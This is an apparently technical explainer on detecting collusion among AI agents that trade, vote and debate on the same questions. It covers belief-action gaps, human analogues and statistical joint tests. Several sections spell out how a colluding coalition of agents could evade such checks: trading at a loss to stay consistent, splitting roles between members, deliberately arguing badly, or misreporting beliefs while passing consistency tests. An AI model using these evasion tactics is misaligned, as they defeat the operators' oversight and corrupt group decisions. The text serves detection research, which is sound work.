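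A gap between two actions doesn't show which one was false, but the payoffs can help us judge. If the agent in the worked case believed the probability was 0.30, its trade would lose about 26 points in expectation at b = 100, while an honest trade would have gained 8. If it believed 0.70, the trade was its best choice and the false statement in the debate lost it no points. So unless the agent had a stake elsewhere, it more likely lied in the debate.

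### Innocent causes of a gap

Risk aversion makes a trade look more timid than the belief behind it. A common model assumes that a trader values the logarithm of its wealth. The trader then stops at a price that satisfies

log-odds of belief = log-odds of new price + ln(W_yes ÷ W_no),

where W_yes and W_no are its final wealth under each outcome. Say an agent with 100 points moves the price from 0.50 to 0.60. It will have about 118 points if the answer is yes and 78 if it is no, so its belief must be about 0.70. If it honestly states 0.70 in the debate, an analyst who ignores risk aversion will record a gap of 0.44.

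Budget limits can also keep the price below the probability an agent believes. An agent with 30 points cannot push the price from 0.50 past 0.63, because it would then lose more than 30 points if the answer were no. If an agent spends its whole budget raising the price, the analyst should treat the final price as a minimum estimate of the agent's belief.

Neither caution nor reckless betting can fully explain the gap in the worked case. A cautious agent stops trading before the price reaches its belief, so one that buys up to 0.70 must believe at least 0.70, and the true gap is larger than 1.69. Reckless betting could explain part of the gap, since an agent that bets too much may have a belief anywhere between 0.50 and 0.70. Even then, the gap is at least 0.85.

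Many AI agents trade by a rule of thumb, which an analyst would need to know to infer their beliefs from their trades. In Begin and colleagues' market, agents bought only if their stated confidence exceeded the price, and they spent a share of their wealth equal to the difference (up to 95%). At a price of 0.50, an agent with a confidence of 0.70 and $100 would spend $20 and raise the price to only 0.59. With $300, the same agent would raise it to 0.73. Because the new price depends on the agent's wealth, the analyst would have to work out its confidence by adding the share of wealth it spent (0.20) to the original price.

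Developers have good reason to give agents rules for selecting trades, sizing them and limiting risk. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) found in preliminary tests that such rules improved an agent's results considerably, even though its forecasts stayed the same. Models that choose their own stakes can be erratic. In the simulated market of *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), Qwen 3 Max Thinking mostly bet in proportion to its advantage, but in one round it staked the minimum on every question. Two other models sometimes staked amounts that didn't fit the difficulty of the question. When a model chooses its own stakes, the direction of a trade is therefore better evidence than its size.

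Hedging, however, can reverse the direction of a trade. An agent that will lose money elsewhere if an event happens may buy "yes" as insurance. The formula for risk aversion covers this case if wealth includes the outside stake. Suppose an agent believes 0.30, and before trading it would have 200 points if the answer is no and 50 if it is yes. With the price at 0.50, its best trade is to buy until the price reaches about 0.56. If it then honestly states 0.30, the apparent gap between its trade and its statement is 1.10.

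Linked mechanisms also create new ways to hedge. If both the trade and the debate can earn a reward, an unsure agent can bet on yes and argue for no, so it will probably win one of them. The operator can remove this motive by paying each agent for only one of its actions, chosen at random afterward. Stakes outside the system are harder to address because the operator may not know about them.

News can arrive between two actions. Agents in the ten-agent example see the closing price before they vote and argue, so one that bought up to 0.70 may reasonably change its mind if the market then falls to 0.40. That fall is 1.25 in log-odds, and subtracting it from a gap of 1.69 leaves 0.44. This correction is rough because it assumes every agent reacts to news as the market did, and it fails if a coalition caused the fall. Collecting sealed forecasts, votes and opening arguments at the same time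 would be cleaner, although the trades would still have to happen in sequence.

An LLM's answer may change when it reasons again, even without new information. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An agent that reasons afresh before each action can therefore contradict itself by accident. To reduce this noise, the operator could ask for several private forecasts and average them. Keeping all of an agent's actions in one conversation would also reduce the noise, but the agent might then adjust later actions to match earlier ones.

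The analyst has to leave out any debate side that the operator assigned, but can still use a privately stated probability.

Strategic voting is a subtler problem. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that honest voters who all want the right answer may still have reason to vote against their own evidence. Suppose a group of ten needs eight yes votes to answer yes, both answers start out equally likely, and each agent has separate evidence that is right 60% of the time. An agent whose evidence points to no would put the chance that yes is correct at 40%. But its vote changes the result only if exactly seven of the other nine vote yes. If those nine follow their evidence, seven pieces of evidence then point to yes and three, including its own, point to no. That makes the chance of yes about 84%, so the agent should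 vote yes.

A voter's motive to vote against their own evidence depends on the voting rule. Under a simple majority rule, with an odd number of voters who all have the same kind of evidence, a single vote changes the outcome only when the others are evenly split, and an even split gives the voter no reason to go against their own evidence. An operator who wants to compare votes with trades should therefore avoid supermajority rules where possible.

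### How consistent are people?

Stock analysts recommend whether to buy or sell a company's shares and also forecast its earnings. In *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014) used the difference between the two to separate honest optimism from deliberate distortion. An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic should be too positive in both. One who wants to please the company's managers or attract small investors may combine a very positive recommendation with a more restrained forecast. The study found that this combination was common and was related to how far analysts' incentives differed from investors' interests. Some of these analysts may still have been sincere, because a company with poor earnings can be a good investment if its shares are cheap.

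Researchers can compare mutual funds' votes with their trades. Li, Maug and Schwartz-Ziv (2021), in *When Shareholders Disagree*, matched the votes of 243 actively managed US funds at shareholder meetings with the funds' daily trades in 2010 and 2011. On an average day, a fund had a 2.9% chance of selling a given stock. After a meeting where the majority outvoted the fund on at least one proposal, this chance rose by 0.53 percentage points, or about 18%, and the chance of buying fell by about 21%.

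Li and colleagues attribute this to honest differences of opinion. If a fund opposes a merger and the merger goes through, the fund thinks the company is overvalued and sells, so its vote and its trade reflect the same belief. *How are shareholder votes and trades related?* (Li and Schwartz-Ziv, 2018), an earlier version of the study, also found a positive correlation between funds' votes and their trades before the meeting. However, on shareholder-sponsored proposals, which made up only about 2% of the total, outvoted funds tended to buy rather than sell.

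Gao, Huang and Pi (2026), in *Strategic Voting and Informational Rents*, looked for trades that contradict votes. Suppose a fund privately knows that a proposal is good for the company. Voting yes would help reveal this to other investors through the vote count, so the fund may prefer to vote no and, if the proposal passes anyway, buy shares while they are still underpriced. The sign of this kind of voting is that a fund buys after losing a close vote or sells after winning one.

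Funds made such contrary trades 22.2% of the time on average, and traded in the opposite, more obviously sincere direction 20.3% of the time. In the remaining cases they mostly didn't trade. Because the two rates are so close, a single contrary trade is almost worthless as evidence. Gao and colleagues point out that funds also trade to rebalance their portfolios, raise cash or react to public news. When the researchers pooled the contrary trades of all funds, they found that these didn't predict returns.

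Each fund's history was more informative. Gao and colleagues ranked funds by how often they had made contrary trades over the previous 12 months and selected the top fifth. When these funds' buying after a vote was one standard deviation heavier, the stock's abnormal return over the next six months was about 2.2 percentage points higher. Heavy buying by the other funds had no such relationship. The habit persisted in 35.5% of the top funds, which were in the top fifth again a year later, compared with the 20% expected by chance. An analyst of linked records should therefore look at an agent's gaps over many questions before drawing conclusions from any one gap.

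What a trade implies about a vote depends on the model used to convert one into the other. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Shareholder's Dilemma* disputes the conclusion that funds must hold different opinions if they trade in different directions after a vote. If votes reveal private information only imperfectly, funds with different information have reason to trade in different directions afterward, even if they would all interpret the same facts in the same way. Share prices are also hard to compare with votes because they reflect the value of the whole company. A prediction market, a vote and a debate on the same yes-or-no question avoid that problem.

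### How consistent are AI agents?

Language models from 2024 often contradicted themselves without any evident reason to mislead. Paleka and colleagues asked models logically related forecasting questions and counted a contradiction as a violation if it was at least as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. For a question and its negation, that is a gap of at least 0.4 in log-odds. OpenAI's o1-mini violated this standard on 58% of pairs made up of a question from a forecasting platform and its negation, and 56% of the time when the question was only reworded.

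A later test, which used a different measure, found smaller contradictions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against a model's inconsistent forecasts. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% on six occasions. By comparison, if a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%, a bettor can bet against both for $0.90 and be sure of collecting $1.

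Well-calibrated confidence can still be inconsistent. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, models gave lower confidence to the logically easier question 31% of the time, even though common methods of measuring their confidence looked well calibrated.

These tests compare statements with other statements, but detecting a cross-mechanism gap also requires comparing statements with actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that models' actions often didn't match the confidence they had stated elsewhere. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) distinguishes several possible explanations for such a mismatch, namely wrong beliefs about the situation, unsuitable preferences, and a failure to act on the beliefs and preferences the model has.

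Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's decision reveals information that its stated probability leaves out. They gave four models medical cases, asking for the probability of a disease in one conversation and a diagnosis in another. If the probability contained all the model's information, adding the diagnosis would not help predict whether the patient was ill. It did help in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. The effect was modest for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by about 5% to 6% on average for the two versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

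Smolin and Wilder's results are more encouraging for converting actions into beliefs. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and a game about identifying a hidden "werewolf". Some prompts asked for probabilities, others for decisions or hypothetical bets. For each case, they inferred a single number, the model's belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, these predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

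The format of the decision mattered much more for weaker models. They often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action that the prompt described in terms of errors or cutoffs, which Smolin and Wilder note could be risk aversion. These effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they examined for this. Converting trades into beliefs should therefore be more reliable for current frontier models than for the small models in many multi-agent experiments.

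Consistency doesn't prove honesty, though. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. A coalition could likewise keep its trades, votes and arguments consistent with one another.

None of these AI experiments combined all three mechanisms, so an operator would have to measure the usual gap directly, preferably with the same agents on questions that nobody has reason to manipulate. Subtracting each agent's average gap from its later ones would remove the effect of stable habits such as cautious trading. The remaining variation determines how surprising a particular gap is. If honest gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, only one or two of the 2,000 agent-question pairs in the example would have a gap of at least 1.69 in either direction. With a standard deviation of 1.0, about 180 would.

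## Do colluders contradict themselves from one mechanism to another?

Colluders contradict themselves only when they gain by it, which depends on what each mechanism rewards. If a vote decides what the market pays, they do best by trading and voting in the same direction. If the market pays according to the real outcome, a coalition that wants a false decision earns the most by trading on the truth and voting against it. Members can avoid this contradiction by trading at a loss. They can also hide it by having some members trade and others vote, so that no member has two records to compare.

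### When the vote settles the market

*Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das, 2016) analyzes a game in which two agents, Alice and Bob, trade on a result that they later decide by voting. Each starts with a private signal about the question, either 0 or 1. The price begins at 0.50. Alice trades once, and then Bob either trades once or, with known probability π, stays out of the market. Finally, both vote 0 or 1 at the same time, and the contract pays the average vote, which is 0, ½ or 1. If Bob stayed out, the model assumes that he votes his signal honestly. If he traded, he casts whichever vote earns him the most, as Alice always does.

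The calculations are simplest under the quadratic rule, a market scoring rule that pays for reducing the squared error of the price. A trader who moves the price from p₀ to p earns

(v − p₀)² − (v − p)² = p₀² − p² + 2v(p − p₀),

where v is the average vote. Only the last term depends on the vote. If Alice has lowered the price, p − p₀ is negative, so she earns more when v is low. She therefore votes 0, regardless of her signal or Bob's vote. If she has raised the price, she votes 1 for the same reason.

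Bob can work out Alice's vote from her trade. If she moves the price to 0.75, he knows that she will vote 1, so he can make the votes average 1 by agreeing with her or ½ by opposing her. Before voting, he can move the price to whichever average he plans to produce. Both options earn him 0.0625, and in equilibrium he agrees with her.

| Agent | Price before → after trade | Vote | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
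| Alice | 0.50 → 0.75 | 1 | 0.50² − 0.25² = 0.1875 |
| Bob | 0.75 → 1.00 | 1 | 0.25² − 0² = 0.0625 |

Alice can't take a larger share. If she moved the price to 0.80, Bob would earn 0.04 by agreeing but 0.09 by opposing her, so he would oppose her and she would lose 0.09. Under the logarithmic rule, the highest price at which Bob still cooperates is 0.80. With b = 100, Alice would then earn 47 points and Bob 22, and their total is the most the operator can lose.

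These profits are the same whatever the two signals were. Alice and Bob also don't need secret messages, because Alice's trade is enough to coordinate them.

This collusive equilibrium occurs when Bob is likely enough to trade. Otherwise, Alice treats him as an honest voter and moves the price to the average vote she expects. Suppose she assigns a probability of q₀ = 0.25 to Bob's signal being 0, as she would if both answers started out equally likely, each signal was right about 85% of the time, and hers was 1. If there were a 97% chance that Bob would not trade, she would raise the price to 0.86 and vote 1. Her price would then contain real information. If Bob did trade, he would push the price back to 0.50 and vote 0.

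For q₀ = 0.25, the equilibrium switches at π ≈ 0.954, so colluding is Alice's best choice once the chance that Bob will trade reaches about 5%. The switching point depends on the scoring rule and on Alice's information. Under the logarithmic rule, it falls to 0.80 if she has no idea which signal Bob received.

In both equilibria, anyone who trades also votes in the direction of the trade, so a test for contradictions would find none. The trades imply beliefs about the vote, which the traders control, and reveal little about the original question. A calibration audit could show that the market always settles at 1 when Alice's price is 0.75 and Bob trades, but an honest, cautious trader could produce the same pattern.

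Two agents who control the whole result are an extreme case. Chakraborty and Das sketch an extension with additional honest voters. It has the same two types of equilibrium, but Bob's decision to agree with Alice can depend on his signal. In practice, some voters do have conflicts of interest. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* found that at least one voter had a financial stake in the bet in nearly one in five disputes.

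Traders can also influence a settlement without voting. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if the price of bitcoin rises over five minutes. Someone who holds the contract can buy bitcoin just before the deadline to push up its price. Both the bet and the purchase are consistent with expecting bitcoin to rise, so comparing them wouldn't expose the manipulation. The evidence came from the timing of trades and price changes. After the contract launched, net order flow on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before settlement, and part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds.

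Dai and colleagues examined the roughly 1,600 five-minute periods with the most unusual late order flow. When that flow ran against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on a 60-second average price, and the pattern largely disappeared. This is good evidence that traders push a settlement toward their bets if they can, but it doesn't show whether they worked together.

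A debate can also settle a market. If the judge's verdict decides the payout, an agent that bought "yes" has an incentive to argue for yes. In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) propose a related design in which traders submit evidence, and the market can settle on an answer with a probability that depends on how much of the evidence supports it. They point out that a trader's belief about the event then differs from its belief about the settlement, because the trader can influence the settlement by withholding evidence.

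A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the evidence affects the result. Suppose 100 submissions would split evenly, but one trader withholds four that favor "no", and two new ones for each side replace them, so "yes" leads 52 to 48. At a temperature of 0.1, this raises the chance of a "yes" settlement from 50% to about 60%. At a temperature of 1, the chance rises only to 51%, but even unanimous evidence would produce the right settlement only 73% of the time.

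Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, try to keep voters honest by paying them. Each contract pays the share of yes votes, and each voter earns a payment if its vote matches that of a randomly chosen other voter. Let n be the number of contracts a voter holds, m the number of voters, and δ the difference that a voter's own evidence makes to the chance it assigns to another voter seeing a yes. If everyone else votes honestly, a voter does best by voting honestly as long as

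k ≥ 2|n| ÷ (m × δ),

where k sets the size of the payments. With ten voters, 50 contracts and δ = 0.8, k must be at least $12.50. A false vote would change the value of each contract by $0.10 and earn the voter $5, which is also what it would lose on average in matching payments.

This protection fails against a coalition. If three voters with 50 contracts each all vote falsely, they change the value of 150 contracts by $0.30 each and gain $45. If yes and no evidence are equally common, a match pays $6.25, so the three voters would lose at most $18.75 in payments. Freeman and colleagues also suggest assigning voters to markets only after trading closes, which would make it harder for a coalition to plan its bets around its votes.

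### When the market pays on the real outcome

The incentives are different in the ten-agent example, where the market pays according to what happens and the vote is unpaid. Suppose A1, A2 and A3 believe that an event has a 30% chance but want the group to decide "yes", perhaps because they benefit from it. They would lose money by trading against their belief, but not by voting against it. If the price has no effect on the decision, their most profitable plan is to move the price to 0.30 and vote yes, which creates a gap of at least 0.85 in log-odds between the price and their votes.

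A member could hide the gap by trading as if it believed its own vote. Under the quadratic rule, an agent that believes q and moves the price from p₀ to r has an expected profit of

q[(1 − p₀)² − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[p₀² − r²] = (q − p₀)² − (q − r)².

The last term is zero for an honest trade, so staying consistent lowers the agent's expected earnings by (q − r)², whatever the starting price. An agent that believes the probability is 0.3 but trades to 0.7 loses 0.4² = 0.16 per question relative to an honest trade. If the price starts at 0.50, the honest trade would earn 0.04 in expectation, and the false one would lose 0.12.

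For the logarithmic rule, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, give the equivalent cost:

b × [q ln(q ÷ r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − r))].

The table compares the two rules for an agent that believes 0.30.

| Price the agent sets | Cost, quadratic rule | Cost, logarithmic rule (b = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 0.60 | 0.09 | 18 |
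| 0.70 | 0.16 | 34 |
| 0.90 | 0.36 | 103 |

A yes vote is compatible with any belief of at least 0.50, so the agent only has to move the market price to 0.50 to appear consistent, which costs 0.04. If it also states a probability of 0.70 in the debate, it has to move the price to 0.70, which costs 0.16. Asking debaters for probabilities therefore makes consistent lies more expensive, although a coalition could keep the cost down by stating 0.51.

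The operator can also make consistency more expensive for colluders by raising the stakes. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) gives a form of the quadratic rule in which a factor b scales every profit and loss, as in the logarithmic rule. Setting b at $625 would make the trade to 0.70 cost $100, but the operator could then lose up to $156 per question in a market that opens at 0.50.

Whether a coalition pays this price depends on what it expects to gain from the false decision and how much it fears an investigation. If a gap carries a 10% chance of a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.10. A member would rather risk that than pay 0.16, but it would pay 0.04 to match a vote alone. Paying also creates different evidence, because the member's trades lose money. Over four questions like this one, the expected loss is 0.48. If the questions were unrelated, luck alone would give that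 total a standard deviation of about 0.37, so four questions are too few to distinguish a consistent liar from an unlucky forecaster.

If the decision depends on the market price as well as the vote, a false trade also helps the coalition get the decision it wants. Chen and colleagues study an agent whose outside payoff rises with the final price. Honest trading breaks down if the agent expects to gain more from misleading the next trader than it loses in the market. A colluder's trade and vote would then agree again, because the coalition wants both to be false.

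An outside stake can also lead an honest agent to trade past its belief. In the model of Chen and colleagues, an agent with favorable evidence may set an extreme price to prove that it isn't bluffing. Suppose an agent will gain 30 points if others think its evidence favors yes, and the others know this. At b = 100, an agent that believes 0.40 would lose only 8 points on average by setting the price to 0.60, so that price isn't convincing. If it set the price to 0.77, it would lose 31 points on average, more than it could gain, while an agent that believes 0.60 would lose only about 7. If the honest agent sets the price to 0.77 and then privately states 0.60, an analyst will record a gap of 0.80 in log odds.

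Even a gap that involves a false vote does not prove a coalition, because a lone shareholder may have the same motive as a mutual fund that votes against a proposal it privately favors. *Voting and Trading* (Meirowitz and Pi, 2020) models shareholders who vote on a company's policy and can trade after seeing the result. A share is worth $1 if the company chose the right policy and nothing otherwise. Suppose there are five shareholders, each with separate evidence that is right 70% of the time, and investors assume that everyone votes honestly. One shareholder has evidence against a merger, while three of the other four vote for it.

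The merger passes however she votes. If she votes honestly, the tally is 3–2 and the shares trade at $0.70. If she votes for the merger instead, the tally is 4–1 and the price rises to $0.93. She knows the shares are worth only $0.70 on average, so she sells and gains 23 cents a share. In the model, this kind of false vote never earns less than an honest one, even if it changes the decision. Meirowitz and Pi conclude that fully honest voting can't be an equilibrium.

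Holding the vote after the market closes, as in the ten-agent example, removes this motive because nobody can trade on the result.

### When members divide the work

If A1 buys contracts but doesn't vote, and A2 votes but doesn't trade, neither agent's trades can be compared with its votes. Where the vote settles the market, this split also defeats the payments that Freeman and colleagues propose, because their formula depends on how many contracts each voter holds, and A2 holds none. A1 can share its profits with A2 afterward.

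Prosecutors in New York allege a similar division of roles in a baseball betting case. KSL's *Fate of Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz goes to jury Wednesday* reports their claim that the two pitchers gave gamblers inside information about their pitches, and that the gamblers made at least $460,000 from it. Both players have pleaded not guilty, and their lawyers deny that they intentionally gave gamblers useful information. The jury was due to begin deliberating on December 2, 2026. If the allegations are true, comparing each person's bets with his own pitches would have revealed nothing, because different people did the betting and the pitching. The prosecution relied on evidence connecting the pitchers to the gamblers, including text messages and testimony from alleged participants.

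The operator can prevent the simplest division of labor by requiring every agent to trade, vote and argue. In the ten-agent example, A2 would then have to trade honestly and reveal a gap between its trade and its vote, pay for a trade that matches its false vote, or stop voting falsely.

But a partner can recover the cost of a consistent trade. Suppose the price is 0.50, all three members believe 0.30, and they trade one after another under the quadratic rule. A1 raises the price to 0.70, A2 leaves it there, and A3 lowers it to 0.30. A1 expects to lose 0.12 and A3 expects to gain 0.16, so the coalition expects to gain 0.04, the same as if it had moved the price straight to 0.30. A1 and A2 can then cast false yes votes, and A3 can vote no, with no gaps between their trades and votes and no overall cost to the coalition.

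This works only if no honest trader trades first and takes the profit from correcting the price. When ten agents trade in random order, there is a 20% chance that one of A1's two partners trades immediately after it. Random order is therefore a useful defense if agents can't choose when to trade.

The example also shows why an analyst should add up a coalition's profits instead of judging each member's incentives separately. Similarly, Chun and Shachter (2012) proved in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* that when an operator pays forecasters separately for accuracy, coalition members who disagree can coordinate their reports so that their total payment rises whatever happens. Under the quadratic rule, they can do this by all reporting the average of their beliefs, as *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021) explains.

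Suppose two agents believe an event has probability 0.30 and 0.70, and each is penalized by its squared error. If both report honestly, their penalties total 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.50, the total is 0.50, which is 0.08 lower either way. Sealed forecasts would otherwise be a good benchmark for each agent's belief, but two colluders could distort them just to reduce their combined penalty, without wanting to influence any decision. If the second agent then honestly moved a market price to 0.70, the gap between that price and its sealed forecast would be 0.85 in log-odds.

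Colluders can also divide roles in a debate in a way that implied beliefs don't reveal. A3 could trade down to 0.30, vote no and argue for no, but deliberately argue badly so that A1 and A2 win. A3's positions would all be sincere and consistent, so an analyst would need to know how well A3 normally argues to notice that it was arguing badly on purpose.

### Which test fits which payments

| Situation | What the coalition does | Gap in a member's record | Suitable comparison |
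|---|---|---|---|
| The vote or verdict settles the market | Trades and votes the same way | None | Votes of agents with and without a stake |
| The market pays on the real outcome and the vote is unpaid | Trades on the truth and votes against it | Yes | Each agent's trades with its own votes |
| The same payments, but members pay to stay consistent | Trades at a loss to match its votes | Little or none | Trading losses on questions where members vote together |
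| Members can skip a mechanism or share profits | Some members trade and others vote falsely | None | One agent's trades with another agent's votes |

When the vote settles the market, the analyst needs a benchmark from outside the traders' own records. Voters without contracts can provide one if they saw the same evidence and aren't secretly working for a trader. If they split evenly on a question while every voter holding "yes" contracts votes yes, the contracts may have influenced the votes. But honest traders would show some of this pattern too, because people who expect a yes tend to buy "yes". Assigning voters at random after trading closes, and comparing how the same agents vote with and without a stake, would make this test more convincing.

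A test based on individual gaps works best if the market pays on an outcome that the agents can't influence, every agent has to take part in every mechanism, and false trades are expensive. That rules out many of the questions people use votes and debates for, since there may be no later outcome to settle a market on.

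## How can several agents be tested together across mechanisms?

A coalition that divides its work, or pays to keep each member's actions consistent, may leave no mismatch in any single agent's record. But its members still have to act on the same questions, and a joint test looks for that overlap. The independence test for bid rigging correlates the residuals, or unexplained parts, of two firms' bids in one auction market. The joint test extends this to every combination of trades, votes and debate sides. In *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related test on bids alone, measuring how strongly AI agents' residuals moved together in a simulated auction.

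### Models of honest behavior

In the ten-agent example, the analyst starts with a model of what an honest agent would do in each mechanism. For the market, it could be a regression:

expected log-odds of new price = αᵢ + β₁ (log-odds of current price) + β₂ (place in trading order) + β₃ (type of question).

Each agent i has its own constant αᵢ, so a habit such as steady optimism doesn't count as suspicious. A similar formula, with the closing price in place of the current price, predicts the log-odds that the agent votes yes, and another predicts its debate side. The residual is what the agent did minus what the model expected, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. On question 2, A1 and A2 sold "yes" and then supported it. If that market closed at 0.32, the residuals might look like this:

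| Agent | Expected price | Actual price | Trade residual (log-odds) | Predicted chance of a yes vote | Vote residual | Predicted chance of arguing yes | Debate residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.42 | 15% | +0.85 | 12% | +0.88 |
| A2 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.27 | 20% | +0.80 | 15% | +0.85 |
| A4 | 0.31 | 0.33 | +0.09 | 10% | −0.10 | 10% | −0.10 |

Xu and colleagues compared three versions of their model to see how much the choice of public information matters. The simplest used two of the six public features of each order, the next used all six, and the strictest added their squares and interactions. Between agents running on different language models, the average correlation fell from 0.023 to almost exactly zero.

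The strictest version also used five-fold cross-fitting. In the example, the analyst would divide the 200 questions into five groups of 40, fit the model on 160 questions and calculate residuals only for the other 40, then repeat for each group. Without cross-fitting, a flexible model can fit the noise in the data it was fitted on and create correlations that aren't real.

If nearly every pair of agents fails the independence test, the model itself may be wrong. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) applied the single-market test to 14 pairs of bidders that had at least 15 auctions in common, and rejected independence for all but one pair. Either almost all of these bidders colluded or the regression left out something that affected them all, and the correlations alone are not enough to tell which.

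### Independence and exchangeability across mechanisms

With three mechanisms, conditional independence has to cover all of an agent's actions at once. Let eᵢ be agent i's trade, vote and debate residuals on a question. Two agents i and j satisfy the condition if, given the public information, knowing eᵢ doesn't help predict any part of eⱼ. One agent's three residuals may still be closely related, since an agent with private reasons to expect a yes will buy, vote and argue accordingly.

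Exchangeability must now also cover all three actions, so an agent's vote shouldn't depend on which rival moved the price. Suppose A2 tends to vote yes after A1 raises the price more than expected, but not after equally large moves by A4. If the closing price is the same in both cases, A2 has little honest reason to treat them differently, unless A1 is known to be the better forecaster. The difference is even harder to explain if the market hides traders' names.

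Controlling for the closing price can make honest agents look slightly opposed, as removing each question's average does. If the price reflects the average of the agents' private evidence, then at any given price, the stronger one agent's evidence is, the weaker the others' must be, and their votes may reflect this. The operator could avoid this problem by collecting sealed votes before trading starts.

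Honest agents may also share a cause that the analyst can't observe, which makes them look too similar. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, deal with a comparable problem in the internal states of language models. They reduce each pair's similarity by the average similarity between its members and outsiders. Applied to correlations, this becomes

contrast = rᵢⱼ − average of all rᵢₖ and rⱼₖ,

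where k runs over the other eight agents. If honest pairs in the example had a correlation of 0.25 and colluding pairs 0.40, the contrast would be 0.13 for A1 and A2 and zero for two honest agents.

The subtraction works only if honest agents are exchangeable. Molinari and Bettineschi measured performance by the probability that a collusive episode scores higher than an honest one, which is 0.50 for guessing. Their method averaged 0.92 in scenarios where the agents shared a role, but 0.52 in scenarios that gave agents different roles and observed each agent only once. When roles differ, two honest agents with similar jobs can resemble each other more than they resemble the other agents.

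### Nine correlations and a shuffled baseline

The analyst can correlate each of A1's three residuals with each of A2's, which gives nine correlations over the 200 questions. Three pair residuals from the same mechanism, and six pair residuals from different ones, such as A1's trades and A2's votes.

The six cross-mechanism correlations are most useful against a coalition whose members divide the work between mechanisms. Suppose that on ten questions A1 sets the price two standard deviations higher than the model predicts, and A2 votes yes although the market still points to no. As in the earlier example, honest agents vote against the price 10% of the time. The correlation between A1's trades and A2's votes would then average about 0.22, while the correlation between their votes would be about zero.

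A permutation test shows how large a correlation could arise by chance. It keeps A1's record fixed and randomly reassigns A2's actions among the 200 questions, so A1's actions on question 2 might be paired with A2's actions on question 117. This removes any link between the two agents but preserves the habits of each. The analyst repeats the shuffle 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as far from zero as the real one. If this happens 30 times, the p-value is about 0.003.

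A2's trade, vote and debate side on a question must stay together in every shuffle. Each agent's own actions are related, so the nine correlations tend to be high or low together even if the two agents are honest. Suppose the analyst divides each correlation by its standard error and adds up the nine results. If every pair of an agent's own residuals has a correlation of 0.5, this sum has a standard deviation of 6 for honest pairs of agents. Shuffling A2's trades, votes and debate sides separately would give an estimate of only 4.2, so a test designed to flag 5% of honest pairs would flag about 17%.

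*Correcting Confounding via Random Selection of Background Variables* (2022) explains that permutation tests control the false-alarm rate exactly, even if the data aren't normally distributed. However, the shuffled items, here the questions, have to be exchangeable. Honest votes are much harder to predict at a price of 0.50 than at 0.95, so all agents have their largest residuals on the same questions. Suppose half of the 200 questions were priced at 0.50, and agents voted for the favored outcome 95% of the time on the other half. Shuffling across all 200 would make a test set to a 5% false-alarm rate flag about 10% of honest pairs. The analyst can prevent this by shuffling only among questions with similar prices.

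No shuffle can distinguish collusion from a hidden cause that affects several agents on the same question, such as a misleading background file. Shuffling breaks the links that either one creates between agents, so both look unusual compared with the shuffled baseline. The analyst has to account for hidden causes beforehand, through a better model or a comparison with other pairs.

### Correcting for 405 tests

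Ten agents form 45 pairs, and nine correlations for each pair make 405 tests. At the 5% level, about 20 would be significant even if every agent were honest.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which leaves about 0.012% for each. With 200 questions, the smallest significant correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.27. The coalition that divided its work on ten questions, with an average correlation of 0.22, would exceed the new threshold only about a quarter of the time.

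Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests overlap, as these do. Xu and colleagues also calculated a threshold from the largest correlation among all pairs in shuffled data. In the example, the analyst would repeatedly shuffle each agent's record independently, recalculate all 405 correlations and keep the one farthest from zero. The threshold is the absolute value that only 5% of the kept correlations exceed. This accounts for the overlap without the analyst having to measure it.

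An analyst who can tolerate some false leads may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one no greater than 5% × rank ÷ 405. It flags that result and all those with smaller p-values. The threshold for the tenth-smallest p-value, for instance, is 0.12%, ten times the Bonferroni limit. The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which the analyst can't take for granted here.

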